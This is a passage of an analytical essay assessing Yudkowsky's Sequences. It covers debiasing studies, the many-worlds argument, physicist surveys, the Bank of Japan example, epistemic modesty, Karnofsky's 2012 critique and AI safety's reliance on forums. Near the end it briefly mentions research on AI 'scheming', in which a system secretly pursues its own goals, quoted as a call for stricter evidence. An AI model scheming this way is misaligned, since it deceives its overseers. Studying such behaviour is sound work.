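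Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game and a video that taught people about biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks). The game let players make mistakes, gave them personal feedback and had them practise. It reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% or more both times. Morewedge's group later found that graduate students who had already played such a game did better on a business case, though they hadn't been told it tested for bias.

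*Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports that ordinary teaching can also reduce bias. It defines a bias as a tendency, which only sometimes leads to an error. For example, someone with a habit of driving on the right makes a mistake in England but not in France. A lower score on a test of bias therefore does not guarantee better decisions. The forecasting tournaments provide stronger evidence on this point because Tetlock and Mellers compared people's answers with what happened.

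These results make it more plausible that the Sequences help. Yudkowsky teaches some of the same material as the forecasting course, and the video shows that people can benefit from instruction without practice. Someone who reads several hundred essays also spends far more than an hour on the subject. But the tested courses concentrated on a few skills, and the researchers tested people on tasks close to what the courses taught. Readers of the Sequences usually get no exercises or scores, which Yudkowsky considered his largest mistake. None of the researchers tested whether training improves arguments about events decades away.

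Nobody appears to have directly tested whether reading the Sequences or the novel HPMOR improves reasoning, though a test would be simple to design. The volunteers who gave copies of HPMOR to olympiad winners, for example, could have sent books to a random half of a list and later compared how well the two halves reasoned.

### "It's not that great"

Some of LessWrong's own writers expected the benefits to be small. In 2009, Scott Alexander argued in *Extreme Rationality* that techniques from Overcoming Bias and LessWrong give an intelligent, scientifically literate person little practical benefit beyond ordinary good sense. Another user had asked community members how the techniques had improved their lives. Only a handful replied, and most of the benefits they named were not very practical. Alexander thought even those reports were probably inflated, because people who have spent months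 studying something want to believe it helped.

He guessed that the correlation between advanced rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that differences in rationality account for about 1% of the variation in success (0.1² = 0.01). He gave three reasons for expecting a low number. Many people already know what they should do but lack the willpower to do it, so better decisions don't help them. People also tend to think clearly about their own business, even if they think badly about politics or religion. And many skills don't depend on explicit reasoning, so a pool player, for example, doesn't improve by calculating the path of each ball.

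Alexander asked readers to test this by tallying their conscious decisions and noting each one where an advanced technique had at least a one-in-three chance of changing the outcome. He tried it for a few days and reported that he almost never found one. He also failed to act on one of his own decisions, writing the post when he had decided he ought to be studying.

The first person to reply listed common mistakes that better reasoning ought to prevent. People spend years training for a well-paid job without looking up the odds of getting it. They drive too close to the car in front, but avoid swimming because of sharks. They try to persuade others by describing what they themselves want. These mistakes are serious, but the list is not evidence that people who study rationality make fewer of them. Ordinary good sense, which Alexander had excluded from his argument, could also prevent most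 of them.

Alexander was discussing practical benefits such as money and status, and he deliberately left out philosophy and the pursuit of truth. He said he had gained "countless clarity-of-mind benefits" from Overcoming Bias. He also said that people reason worst about abstract subjects that do not affect their daily lives, which in 2009 included the risk from advanced AI. The essays could therefore be more useful for thinking about AI than for getting rich. But someone reasoning about machines that did not yet exist could not find out whether the essays had helped by checking their judgments against results, as a forecaster or an investor soon can.

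## The quantum mechanics essays and trust in scientists

Yudkowsky turned to quantum mechanics about eight months after he began posting daily. *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, a guide to these essays, dates the first to April 9, 2008. Several people asked why a course on rationality needed so much physics. In the original version of *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky attributes the question to Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

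He answered that physics offers unusually clear cases. In healthcare or economics, people often can't say exactly which hypothesis is simplest or what the evidence supports, but he thought that in quantum mechanics they could. He also believed that many physicists had reached the wrong interpretation of the theory by correctly following the rules of science. A reader who worked through the physics would therefore see a case where scientific method and probability theory give different answers.

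### The measurement problem

Physicists describe a small object, such as a photon (a particle of light), with a wavefunction, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each state the object might be in. Schrödinger's equation determines how the amplitudes change, and it allows an object to be in a "superposition" of several states at once. When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, for example, its wavefunction includes both the state in which it is reflected and the state in which it goes through.

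Anyone who measures the photon finds it in only one place. The Born rule gives the chance of each result:

P(result) = |amplitude|²

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the amplitude for a detector to absorb a photon is −i/3. Its size is 1/3, and squaring that gives a probability of 1/9, so the detector should absorb the photon about 111 times in 1,000. An experiment that counted 107 would fit well.

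Schrödinger's equation contains no jump from several states to one. Measuring devices are made of atoms, so a device that measures a superposition should enter a superposition too. In the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment, a detector kills a cat if an unstable atom decays. According to the equation, the cat ends up both dead and alive, and the person who opens the box ends up both horrified and calm. Nobody has ever experienced this. The measurement problem is the problem of explaining why people see a single result.

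One answer is that the wavefunction "collapses", and all but one part of it disappears. Another is the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 and in which nothing disappears. One version of the person sees a dead cat, another sees a live one, and the two versions quickly lose almost all influence on each other. Physicists call this separation decoherence, and each branch then behaves like a separate world.

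### Yudkowsky's argument

A common objection to many-worlds appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that people should not assume more things than they need. Countless unseen worlds seem a lot to assume. In *Decoherence is Simple*, Yudkowsky replies that the razor applies to the length of a theory's laws. He uses a mathematical version called Solomonoff induction, in which each theory is a computer program with the prior probability

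2^(−L),

where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a theory that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts out about a million times less likely. How much the program simulates makes no difference.

People accept that a gram of hydrogen contains about six hundred billion trillion atoms because a few laws cover them all. They would need far more evidence to accept a theory with that many separate laws. Some people once wrongly used Occam's razor to argue that nebulae could not be distant galaxies because that would add too many stars to the universe.

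Yudkowsky also imagines a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from it ever reaching Earth. The simpler assumption is that the ship continues to exist after that point. A theory in which it vanishes contains fewer objects and fits every observation equally well, but it needs an additional law to explain the disappearance.

He sees collapse as an additional law of the same kind. Schrödinger's equation already implies that each version of a person will see one result, so the other versions don't need to disappear. In *Collapse Postulates*, he points out that no experiment supports collapse and lists eight ways it would differ from the rest of physics. For example, it would be the only truly random process and the only one whose influence travels faster than light.

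The last of these is the basis of another argument, about pairs of "entangled" photons, whose measurement results are linked at any distance. Suppose two people light-years apart each measure one photon of a pair, with their detectors set at 20° to each other. Each person has a 50% chance of either result, but they get the same result only about 12% of the time. Physicists have ruled out the explanation that the photons had fixed results from the start and did not affect each other. Yudkowsky argues that if each measurement has only one result, one measurement must influence the other faster than light, contrary to special relativity. In many-worlds, both results occur in both places, and versions of the two people later meet in proportions that match the observed results.

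Yudkowsky concludes in *Many Worlds, One Best Guess* that "Many-worlds wins outright given our current state of evidence". He concedes that an undiscovered law might leave only one world, but considers this about as unlikely as a spinning black hole violating conservation of angular momentum. He thinks the debate should have ended fifty years earlier.

### Objections to the physics

Yudkowsky admits that many-worlds does not explain the Born rule. When a detector has a one-in-nine chance of absorbing a photon, one version of the observer sees the photon absorbed and another does not. Counting versions suggests a probability of one half, but experiments give one ninth. Without the Born rule, many-worlds can't predict how often anything happens, and those frequencies are most of the evidence for quantum theory.

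Several people have tried to derive the rule. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace start from how a rational person would bet on quantum events. Yudkowsky was suspicious of this approach because someone who cared only about the worlds where they won a quantum lottery would still expect to wake up having lost. He was more interested in Robin Hanson's suggestion that large worlds interfere with much smaller ones, producing the right frequencies.

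In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Aaronson considers the rule almost inevitable. He thinks hardly any other rule would make mathematical sense, because the rest of the theory already singles out the squares of the amplitudes. But physicists still disagree about whether quantum theory needs a separate assumption about measurement. In 2025, Kent's *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are not redundant* rejected an attempt by three other physicists to derive the rules for measurement from the rest of the theory.

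If many-worlds needs the Born rule as an extra law, that alone does not make collapse the better theory, because collapse needs the same rule and also has to specify when a collapse happens. But many-worlds would no longer be just the known equation applied to everything. Its supporters would also have to explain what a probability of one ninth means when both results are certain to happen.

#### Other interpretations

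*Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*, a LessWrong post, argues that the essays' central mistake is claiming that many-worlds is *obviously* correct. Its author also rejects many-worlds itself, but objects more strongly to the way Yudkowsky presents the debate as a contest between many-worlds and collapse. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) describes five broad approaches to interpreting quantum mechanics.

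Yudkowsky's argument does count against some of the others. Bohmian mechanics keeps the whole wavefunction and adds particles that always have definite positions, along with a law for how the wavefunction guides them, so its program would probably be longer than that of many-worlds. It is also hard to reconcile with special relativity. Some physicists have proposed changes to Schrödinger's equation that would make collapse happen spontaneously, but experiments have so far found no sign of them.

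Yudkowsky's argument works less well against "epistemic" interpretations, in which the wavefunction represents information about an object rather than the object itself. Collapse is then no stranger than changing a probability after learning something, and nothing has to travel faster than light. Yudkowsky calls this sort of view a "Get Out of Jail Free card", because he thinks the equations could hardly predict so well if they described nothing real.

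That is a serious objection, but it isn't a comparison of program lengths. Someone can also accept Bayesian probability and still disagree with Yudkowsky. Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, whose work led to an epistemic interpretation called QBism, hold a strongly Bayesian view of probability and reject many-worlds. A commenter recommended their papers to Yudkowsky in 2008.

#### Measuring simplicity

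Yudkowsky says that people could write the competing theories as programs and count the lines, but he doesn't do this himself. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that fits a set of observations. A program's length also depends on the programming language, which matters if two theories differ by only a few lines.

It is also unclear what the programs should output. In Solomonoff induction, a program has to predict a sequence of observations, and an experimenter's observations come from only one world. A program that calculates every world needs extra instructions to select the one whose results it prints. LessWrong users who raised this problem doubted that Solomonoff induction would favour many-worlds.

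A defender could reply that someone interested only in predicting observations could delete the spaceship from the program once it was out of reach, but few people would conclude that it no longer existed. This is a reasonable defence of believing in things nobody can observe. But it relies on a judgment about which laws to take literally, so counting lines of code cannot settle the dispute alone.

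Yudkowsky is right that the number of worlds is a poor reason to reject many-worlds. Physicists who favour it make a similar case, often comparing it to Copernicus's discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. Aaronson disputes that comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*. The missing explanation of the Born rule and the existence of other interpretations together make Yudkowsky's near-certainty hard to justify, though neither shows that many-worlds is false.

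Scott Alexander wrote *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) to defend Yudkowsky against the charge of being anti-science, but he also said that he often found Yudkowsky overconfident. Of the four criticisms he answered, he called the one about quantum mechanics potentially the strongest.

### Science or Bayes

In *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky uses "Science", capitalized, to mean the ideal that scientists try to live up to. Under that ideal, a new theory replaces an old one by making a new prediction that experiments confirm. Many-worlds appears to make the same predictions as the standard theory, so physicists who refuse to adopt it are obeying the rules. A Bayesian does not have to wait for a new prediction, because the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence is already more probable. Yudkowsky asks readers to choose between "Science" and "Bayes".

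Yudkowsky does not think the scientific rule is foolish. He describes it as a reaction against people who thought they could understand the universe by thought alone. He argues that if scientists could replace a successful theory with one that merely seemed more elegant, someone would soon propose a theory that included angels.

In the next essay, "Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality", he argues that scientists become attached to their own theories and that nobody can reliably train them out of it. The rule uses that attachment by giving them credit only if they put a theory to a test it could fail and others can replicate the result. This can make the group more reliable than its members. Yudkowsky compares this approach to libertarianism, which he describes as distrust of attractive plans for improving society.

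Yudkowsky also doubts that teaching scientists more mathematics would make the safeguard of experiment unnecessary. His example is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved that Bayesians who start with the same priors cannot agree to disagree. Aumann had also helped with a project that looked for hidden prophecies in the Torah and failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone would want Aumann to think he could do without experiments. Even so, he ends by asking readers whether they will believe in collapse, "Or do you think you're smarter than that?"

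*Science and Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2017) continues the discussion in essays such as "When Science Can't Help" and "Faster Than Science". When a reader asked why he cared about questions nobody could test, Yudkowsky replied that some questions are hard to test now but have extremely important consequences. He added that the reader could probably think of one or two, and he almost certainly meant AI.

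#### Does the example support the lesson?

A participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, a later discussion of the essay, asked how anyone could be sure that a calculation of probabilities was not just "different armchair reasoning". Other people can check a calculation, but there is no finished one for many-worlds, and no experiment has shown which interpretation is correct. The example therefore can't show that a careful reasoner reaches the right answer sooner than science does.

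Another LessWrong user thought physics must have a less controversial example. Someone replied that any current example would be controversial, since most scientists will support whatever ordinary scientific standards favour, and recommended looking in the history of science. Yudkowsky's example of the galaxies might work, because an astronomer who dismissed the complaint about too many stars would have been right before the decisive observations. But people remember the early guesses that proved right and forget most of the wrong ones, so a fair test would have to count both.

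Many-worlds is also a poor example of a truth that scientists missed. A physicist invented it, and Deutsch and Sean Carroll are among the physicists who defend it. A reader who accepts it is siding with some experts against others. Yudkowsky presents this as rejecting the verdict of science, which would require much more confidence in one's own reasoning.

### What physicists and LessWrong users believe

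In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people attending a centenary meeting to take part. About 1,100 people responded, equal to only about 7% of the number emailed, and those who care about interpretations were probably more likely to answer.

Many-worlds was also a minority view in two other surveys. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a poll of 33 people at a conference in 2011. *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, a blog post, gives results for philosophers from a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers.

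| Group | Most common answer | Favoured many-worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2011 | Copenhagen, 42% | 18% |
| Philosophers | Agnostic, 24% | 19% |
| Researchers in *Nature*'s survey, 2025 | Copenhagen, 36% | 15% |

In the Copenhagen interpretation, which students often learn first, an object has no definite properties until someone measures it. Yudkowsky thought that collapse had survived because a historical accident established it in universities. The 2025 survey gives his view some support, because only 20% of respondents who had worked on philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory chose Copenhagen. But CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025), which breaks the results down by career stage, finds a range of views in every generation, so stubborn older professors cannot fully explain why collapse has survived.

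Most of the physicists surveyed were also unsure of their answers. Gibney reports that only 24% thought their preferred interpretation was correct, while the rest called it adequate or merely useful. In the forum discussion *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, DrChinese reads the survey's chart as showing that 3% of all respondents chose many-worlds and were confident in it. If so, only about a fifth of those who chose many-worlds shared Yudkowsky's confidence in it.

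In LessWrong's 2023 census, 428 people estimated the probability that the many-worlds interpretation is correct, instead of choosing a favourite interpretation. The average and median estimates were both 50%, and the middle half ranged from 20% to 80%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the physicists' 15%, because someone who prefers Copenhagen may still think many-worlds has a good chance of being true. Suppose that the physicists who favoured many-worlds would give it 90% and everyone else would give it 10%. Their average would be

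0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 10% = 22%.

The physicists who chose something else would have to give many-worlds about 43% to bring the average up to 50%. So LessWrong users are probably more sympathetic to many-worlds than physicists are, though the essays may not be the reason. People who already liked the idea may have been more likely to join the site, and users may have learned about it from other writers, such as Carroll.

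#### The conclusion or the permission

Most LessWrong users did not adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Only about 15% of those who answered the question gave many-worlds a probability of 90% or more, although 38% of census respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. If those readers answered the question as often as everyone else, at most about 40% of them were that confident, and the true figure is probably lower. A reader who had finished the Sequences and settled on 50% disagreed with both Yudkowsky and most physicists.

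No census question tested whether the essays made readers more willing to disagree with scientists. No lesson from the quantum series was named as most useful by more than one person in 2023. Individual comments are the only direct evidence, and they conflict. One reader said that Yudkowsky had thoroughly convinced them and that studying quantum mechanics had not changed their mind.

Another reader, replying to "Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality" in 2008, admitted that they could not use the full power of Bayes. They thought it right to defer to science, but counted Yudkowsky's opinion as strong evidence for many-worlds and greatly raised their estimate of its probability. They had partly replaced one authority with another instead of reasoning the question through. A third reader later re-examined Yudkowsky's claim about simplicity after noticing that they had never properly checked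 it. They explained that people who have found 100 of someone's statements to be correct check the next one less carefully.

*The Dilemma* quotes a reader with a similar worry. The reader now found many-worlds obvious, but was suspicious of having believed "the first believable explanation I met". The comment delighted Yudkowsky, but he treated it as a sign that the reader was ready to choose between Science and Bayes. Reading someone who defended a different interpretation would have been a better response to the worry.

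As the series ended, another commenter asked whether readers Yudkowsky had persuaded about many-worlds were now supposed to trust him on other unusual claims that he did not argue for in the same detail. The commenter suspected "adverse selection". A writer tends to argue at length for the claims that are easiest to defend, so a strong case for one claim is weak evidence for those he asks readers to take on trust.

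## Attitudes to universities, philosophers and expert consensus

The quantum mechanics essays were the boldest of several in which Yudkowsky criticised how scientists work. In "Outside the Laboratory" (2007), he argued that a scientist who is careful at work but superstitious at home has learned the rules of experiment without learning why they work. A newcomer could easily conclude from these essays that a professional qualification is weak evidence of good judgment, but would find little help in deciding which professions to distrust, or when.

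Yudkowsky tried to provide that help in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book published eight years after he finished the Sequences. One LessWrong user welcomed the book, writing that the Sequences had given readers tools for forming their own opinions, but that readers still had to balance those opinions against the views of people who knew more about the subject.

### When an outsider can beat a field

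The book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), starts with the economic idea of an efficient market. Someone who sees a $20 bill on a quiet street should pick it up. Yudkowsky asked twenty young people whether they had ever found one, and five had. But a bill that has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people could have taken it.

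Yudkowsky uses short-term stock prices as an example of something that people collectively do very well, and he doesn't think he could do better. Firms pay physicists large sums to find mistakes in prices, and the physicists learn quickly whether they were right. Anyone who finds a mistake can make money by trading on it, and those trades correct the price. But when the people who notice an error can't correct it, or wouldn't gain by doing so, it may last for years even if many people can see it.

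He applied the same reasoning to medicine. His wife had severe seasonal depression. Sunshine in Chile had helped, but an hour a day in front of a lightbox had not. He could find no published study of much brighter indoor lighting, but he didn't take this as a sign that it wouldn't work. He spent about $600 and put up 130 LED bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and improved in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

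This is one patient with no comparison group, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. The low cost was reason enough to try it. A commenter thought somebody had probably tried brighter lights before, but news of a treatment nobody can patent often fails to reach family doctors. If so, Yudkowsky had found a failure to spread knowledge, which is a more modest claim than having thought of something medical researchers had missed.

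### The Bank of Japan

The chapter's main example is Yudkowsky's criticism of Japan's monetary policy, which he had called "utterly deranged" in an earlier report because he thought the central bank was creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this. John pointed out that Japan's ageing population and heavy regulation could also explain its slump, and that economists have little data and a poor record of prediction. John had also seen Yudkowsky endorse a mistaken theory of obesity, and had won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

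Yudkowsky answered that the Bank of Japan's governors had little to gain personally from a better policy, since they received no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who recognised the mistake could not change the policy, and they could not profit from their insight because share prices already allowed for the mistake. Nothing in economic theory therefore guaranteed that the Bank would get it right. This meant only that the Bank could be wrong. To judge that it actually was, Yudkowsky relied on economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner, whose earlier predictions he had seen come true.

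Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank came under new leadership and began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation), which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. He presents this as a rare case in which a government tested his advice.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation stayed below the Bank's 2% target until 2022, except for a brief rise in 2014 that he attributed to a sales tax increase. Barnett objected that one of the book's two main stories about knowing better than experts lacked the confirmation Yudkowsky had claimed for it. He did not oppose the new policy itself.

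Sumner replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. He thought the policy had raised output for a time, since share prices rose and unemployment fell even though the working-age population was growing more slowly. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was an exaggeration, because creating money does not affect output in the long run. Barnett roughly agreed. Another LessWrong user argued that the Bank had never created enough money to produce the intended inflation, so Yudkowsky's original claim remained untested.

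In December 2024 the Bank published a review of 25 years of its policy. Tsuru's *The 2% Price Stability Goal Was Too Challenging* commends the Bank for frankly acknowledging its mistakes. But the fault named in Tsuru's title, an inflation target that was too hard to reach, is different from the one Yudkowsky had identified.

Even a clear success would not have shown how often outsiders are right. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he chose a favourable example and that governments tend to adopt only the most mainstream of his proposals. A commenter illustrated the problem with a hypothetical person who proposes 50 policies. Governments adopt 10 of them and 8 work, for an apparent success rate of 80%. If 30 of the 50 would have been disasters, and experts could see this, the true rate is at most 40%.

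As with many-worlds, Yudkowsky chose to side with some experts against others when he criticised the Bank's policy. Nobel laureates had already criticised it, so he had not discovered the supposed error himself.

### Epistemic modesty

Yudkowsky wrote the book partly to oppose what he calls "modest epistemology", the view that people should distrust their unusual conclusions because they may be deluding themselves about their own ability. The programmer Hal Finney had defended an extreme version, in which people adopt the majority opinion on most subjects unless they have very good reasons not to.

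One day after Yudkowsky's chapter appeared on the EA Forum, Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defended a version of modesty based on expert opinion. Lewis argued that in nearly all cases, people should base the probability they give to a claim overwhelmingly on the views of their epistemic peers and superiors, meaning those at least as likely as they are to be right, and give very little weight to what they themselves find most persuasive. He thought that rationalists and effective altruists particularly needed this advice.

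One argument for modesty is symmetry. If two equally capable people disagree, each can say that the other has made a mistake, so the disagreement alone gives neither of them a reason to favour their own side. Another is arithmetic. If n people make independent errors of typical size σ, the typical error of their average is

σ / √n.

If 25 people are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 2. But averaging does not remove a mistake they all share, and Yudkowsky thinks bad incentives produce such mistakes.

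He accepts that disagreement alone proves nothing, but says he reasons from the arguments and from the incentives of the people involved. He also thinks "an agonizing fit of self-doubt" does not help anyone work out where they might do better than a field. One commenter doubted that modest people feel such agony, since they may simply adjust a probability.

Bad incentives are easy to find in almost any profession. Academics need publications, and doctors fear lawsuits. Someone who wants to dismiss a consensus can always blame it on such incentives, so inadequacy can become a "Fully General Counterargument" of the sort Yudkowsky warned about in 2007. Lewis's advice has a different weakness, because a person has to identify the experts before deferring to them, and on a new or divided subject that may be almost as hard as answering the original question.

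Modesty can also harm a group while helping its members. In a comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader described unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn. Each guess is

D × (average guess so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation),

where D is the degree of deference. The higher D is, the more slowly the group approaches the true weight. If D is 1, everyone repeats the first guess.

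Other commenters on *In defence of epistemic modesty* discussed a distinction that helps with this, between "impressions", which people form from the arguments alone, and "beliefs", which also take account of what others think. People can share their impressions and still act on their beliefs. A LessWrong user could then argue for an unpopular view without acting on it, though readers would need to know whether it was an impression or a belief.

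### What the essays owed to philosophers

Yudkowsky was more dismissive of philosophy than of physics. In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director later that year, tried to persuade LessWrong readers that they had more in common with academic philosophers than they realised. In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (Muehlhauser, 2011), he pointed out that LessWrong was largely a philosophy blog and that its standard positions had been standard for half a century in "Quinean naturalism". W. V. Quine, a Harvard philosopher, held that philosophy is continuous with science, so the study of knowledge, for example, should draw on psychology.

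Muehlhauser had arrived at most of the same positions by reading naturalistic philosophers. He did not claim that Yudkowsky had copied these philosophers, and he thought LessWrong's methods deserved credit because its users had got so much right without reading Quine. He also thought most people would learn more from statistics and cognitive science than from Quine's books, but he saw no reason for rationalists to avoid philosophers who agreed with them.

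Yudkowsky was "highly skeptical" and suggested free will as a test. He thought an ordinary naturalist would dismiss the idea as nonsense, whereas he had tried to explain which processes in the brain make people feel they have it. He had seen that approach only in Gary Drescher's work, and had heard that it might be in Daniel Dennett books he hadn't read. He called philosophy a sick field whose members argue instead of facing real-world tests, and wanted novices to study settled physics or mainstream AI. He asked Muehlhauser to show him something impressive philosophers had achieved.

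Muehlhauser replied that most of the useful philosophy on LessWrong, including Yudkowsky's, was not of this special kind. He had already listed more than 20 useful contributions by mainstream philosophers, some of which did explain a puzzle in terms of mental processes. The two eventually agreed that philosophy can be useful and that using its vocabulary sometimes helps. Muehlhauser was himself critical of the profession, and titled another post from that year "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline".

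Both men had a point. Agreeing with Quine in general does not explain free will in particular, so Yudkowsky could have done original work within a familiar tradition. But he judged the field while admitting that he had not read the books in which Dennett might have anticipated him. Many philosophers reject Quine's position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* has a section on their criticisms. Readers who met the position in the Sequences missed these objections, and could take it for plain good sense without realising that philosophers still dispute it.

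### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and people had repeatedly asked him to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In May 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained in detail why he would not recommend it (Karnofsky, 2012).

He criticised the institute's arguments about AI. He thought, for example, that it had ignored the possibility of building advanced AI as a tool that gives answers, like a route planner, instead of an agent that acts on them. He also thought the organisation itself was weak. It had few impressive endorsements, and its two best-known supporters seemed to disagree with its central claims. In his view, it had set no demanding goals for measuring its work and paid too little attention to critics. Its staff spent their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, which he thought did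 not reach the people most likely to build advanced AI.

Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences. He enjoyed them and disagreed with little in them, but he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball would not show that their writer could play. He wanted to see achievements, such as a successful business or a recognised innovation. He feared that, without such evidence, the institute would blame its critics' reasoning when it failed to convince them, and would have no reason to improve its arguments.

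Business success is an imperfect test of good judgment because it depends on much else. But the institute was offering to train others in rationality, so it was fair to ask for some results.

#### What changed

Karnofsky's post became the most upvoted in LessWrong's history, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Holden Karnofsky*, so the site's users were at least willing to reward criticism of its founder's institute. Muehlhauser agreed with much of the post. He listed improvements since September 2011, including a strategic plan and regular progress reports, and expected the institute to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined. The institute had hired a philosopher to write up its work on decision theory for a leading journal. It had also produced a short introduction to AI risk, so beginners no longer had to start with the Sequences, which Muehlhauser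 estimated at over a million words.

When Muehlhauser became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Many of his reforms came straight from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He blamed the long delay on "a gap in general rationality", not on a lack of money. Another commenter had seen several charities take years to learn the same lessons and thought the institute was quite normal. Even so, the institute taught people to think better but had neglected the simple step of asking people who already had the relevant knowledge.

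Karnofsky changed his mind too. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls first assuming that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying about the risks. After getting to know AI researchers and seeing how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He saw the problem as a mix of technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science. In October 2016, a fundraising post by MIRI, as the institute was by then called, listed as recent news a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky worked.

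This case supports Yudkowsky better than the Japanese economy does. Karnofsky had reasoned much as a modest person would and mistaken the experts' silence for an informed opinion. But he corrected the mistake partly by talking to the experts. He could hold his new view of the risk without accepting Yudkowsky's account of it, and he still thought that many effective altruists gave too little weight to trying things and learning from the results.

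### Publishing on forums

Muehlhauser's papers did not move the institute's research into journals. In 2012 he wrote that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place in conversations, emails and online posts, and that a recent three-hour conversation had covered more than a 20-page paper could. He wanted papers mainly to attract busy academics, who use peer review to decide what to read, but he admitted that writing them forced him to be clearer. He complained that readers of an online debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check.

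Another LessWrong user had argued that papers take months to appear, reach few readers and reward conformity. Those complaints became more persuasive as AI research sped up. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years in other fields. Most machine learning researchers now share papers online before review, and many reviewers are overworked or hand the job to a chatbot. Some safety researchers instead publish mainly on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

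The forums gave early researchers quick, detailed discussion that anyone could read for free. They also provided a place to publish on a subject that most academics regarded as very fringe until recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. If the researchers had needed approval from reviewers who dismissed the whole problem, they might have published little.

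They also had reasons for avoiding journals other than speed and prejudice. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that nobody wanted to write them. The first reason would worry anyone who thinks criticism from strangers is useful. Newcomers to the Alignment Forum must earn the trust of existing members before they can become members themselves, even if they work on alignment professionally.

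#### Studies of the community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*), argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and advanced AI have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and methods. They examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, which they describe as supporting one another. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety research posted by the same community. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand how the community's moral convictions and factual claims fit together before judging those claims, which now influence governments.

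Yudkowsky had similarly explained physicists' belief in collapse as a historical accident that universities passed on. Both explanations show how people could come to share a belief without good evidence, but showing that the belief is false would still require examining the arguments.

The simplest definition of AI safety covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that researchers and organisations in the field talk about their work in ways that conflict with this definition. This also matters for publishing, because a community with a narrow idea of its subject will recognise fewer outsiders as colleagues.

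Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work. Another group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research from 50 years ago on language in apes. They warn that a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into what a model does. They want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

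Effective altruists have made similar complaints about their own movement. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* advises readers not to trust the EA Forum or LessWrong much, because of mistaken beliefs about matters such as the value of peer review and experience. A comment on *Disciplined iconoclasm* cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that academic publishing has a rigour that blogs and forums lack.

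The researchers could have kept much of the speed and still sought outside criticism. David Chalmers took the idea of an intelligence explosion from informal discussions, presented it at a conference in 2009 and then published a paper in a philosophy journal, partly to make the argument more rigorous. Safety research has since become popular in computer science departments, so qualified reviewers should be easier to find than in 2012. But Krueger has warned that claims on LessWrong still lead some established researchers to conclude that its users are very confident and know very little.

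## The essays on free will and consciousness

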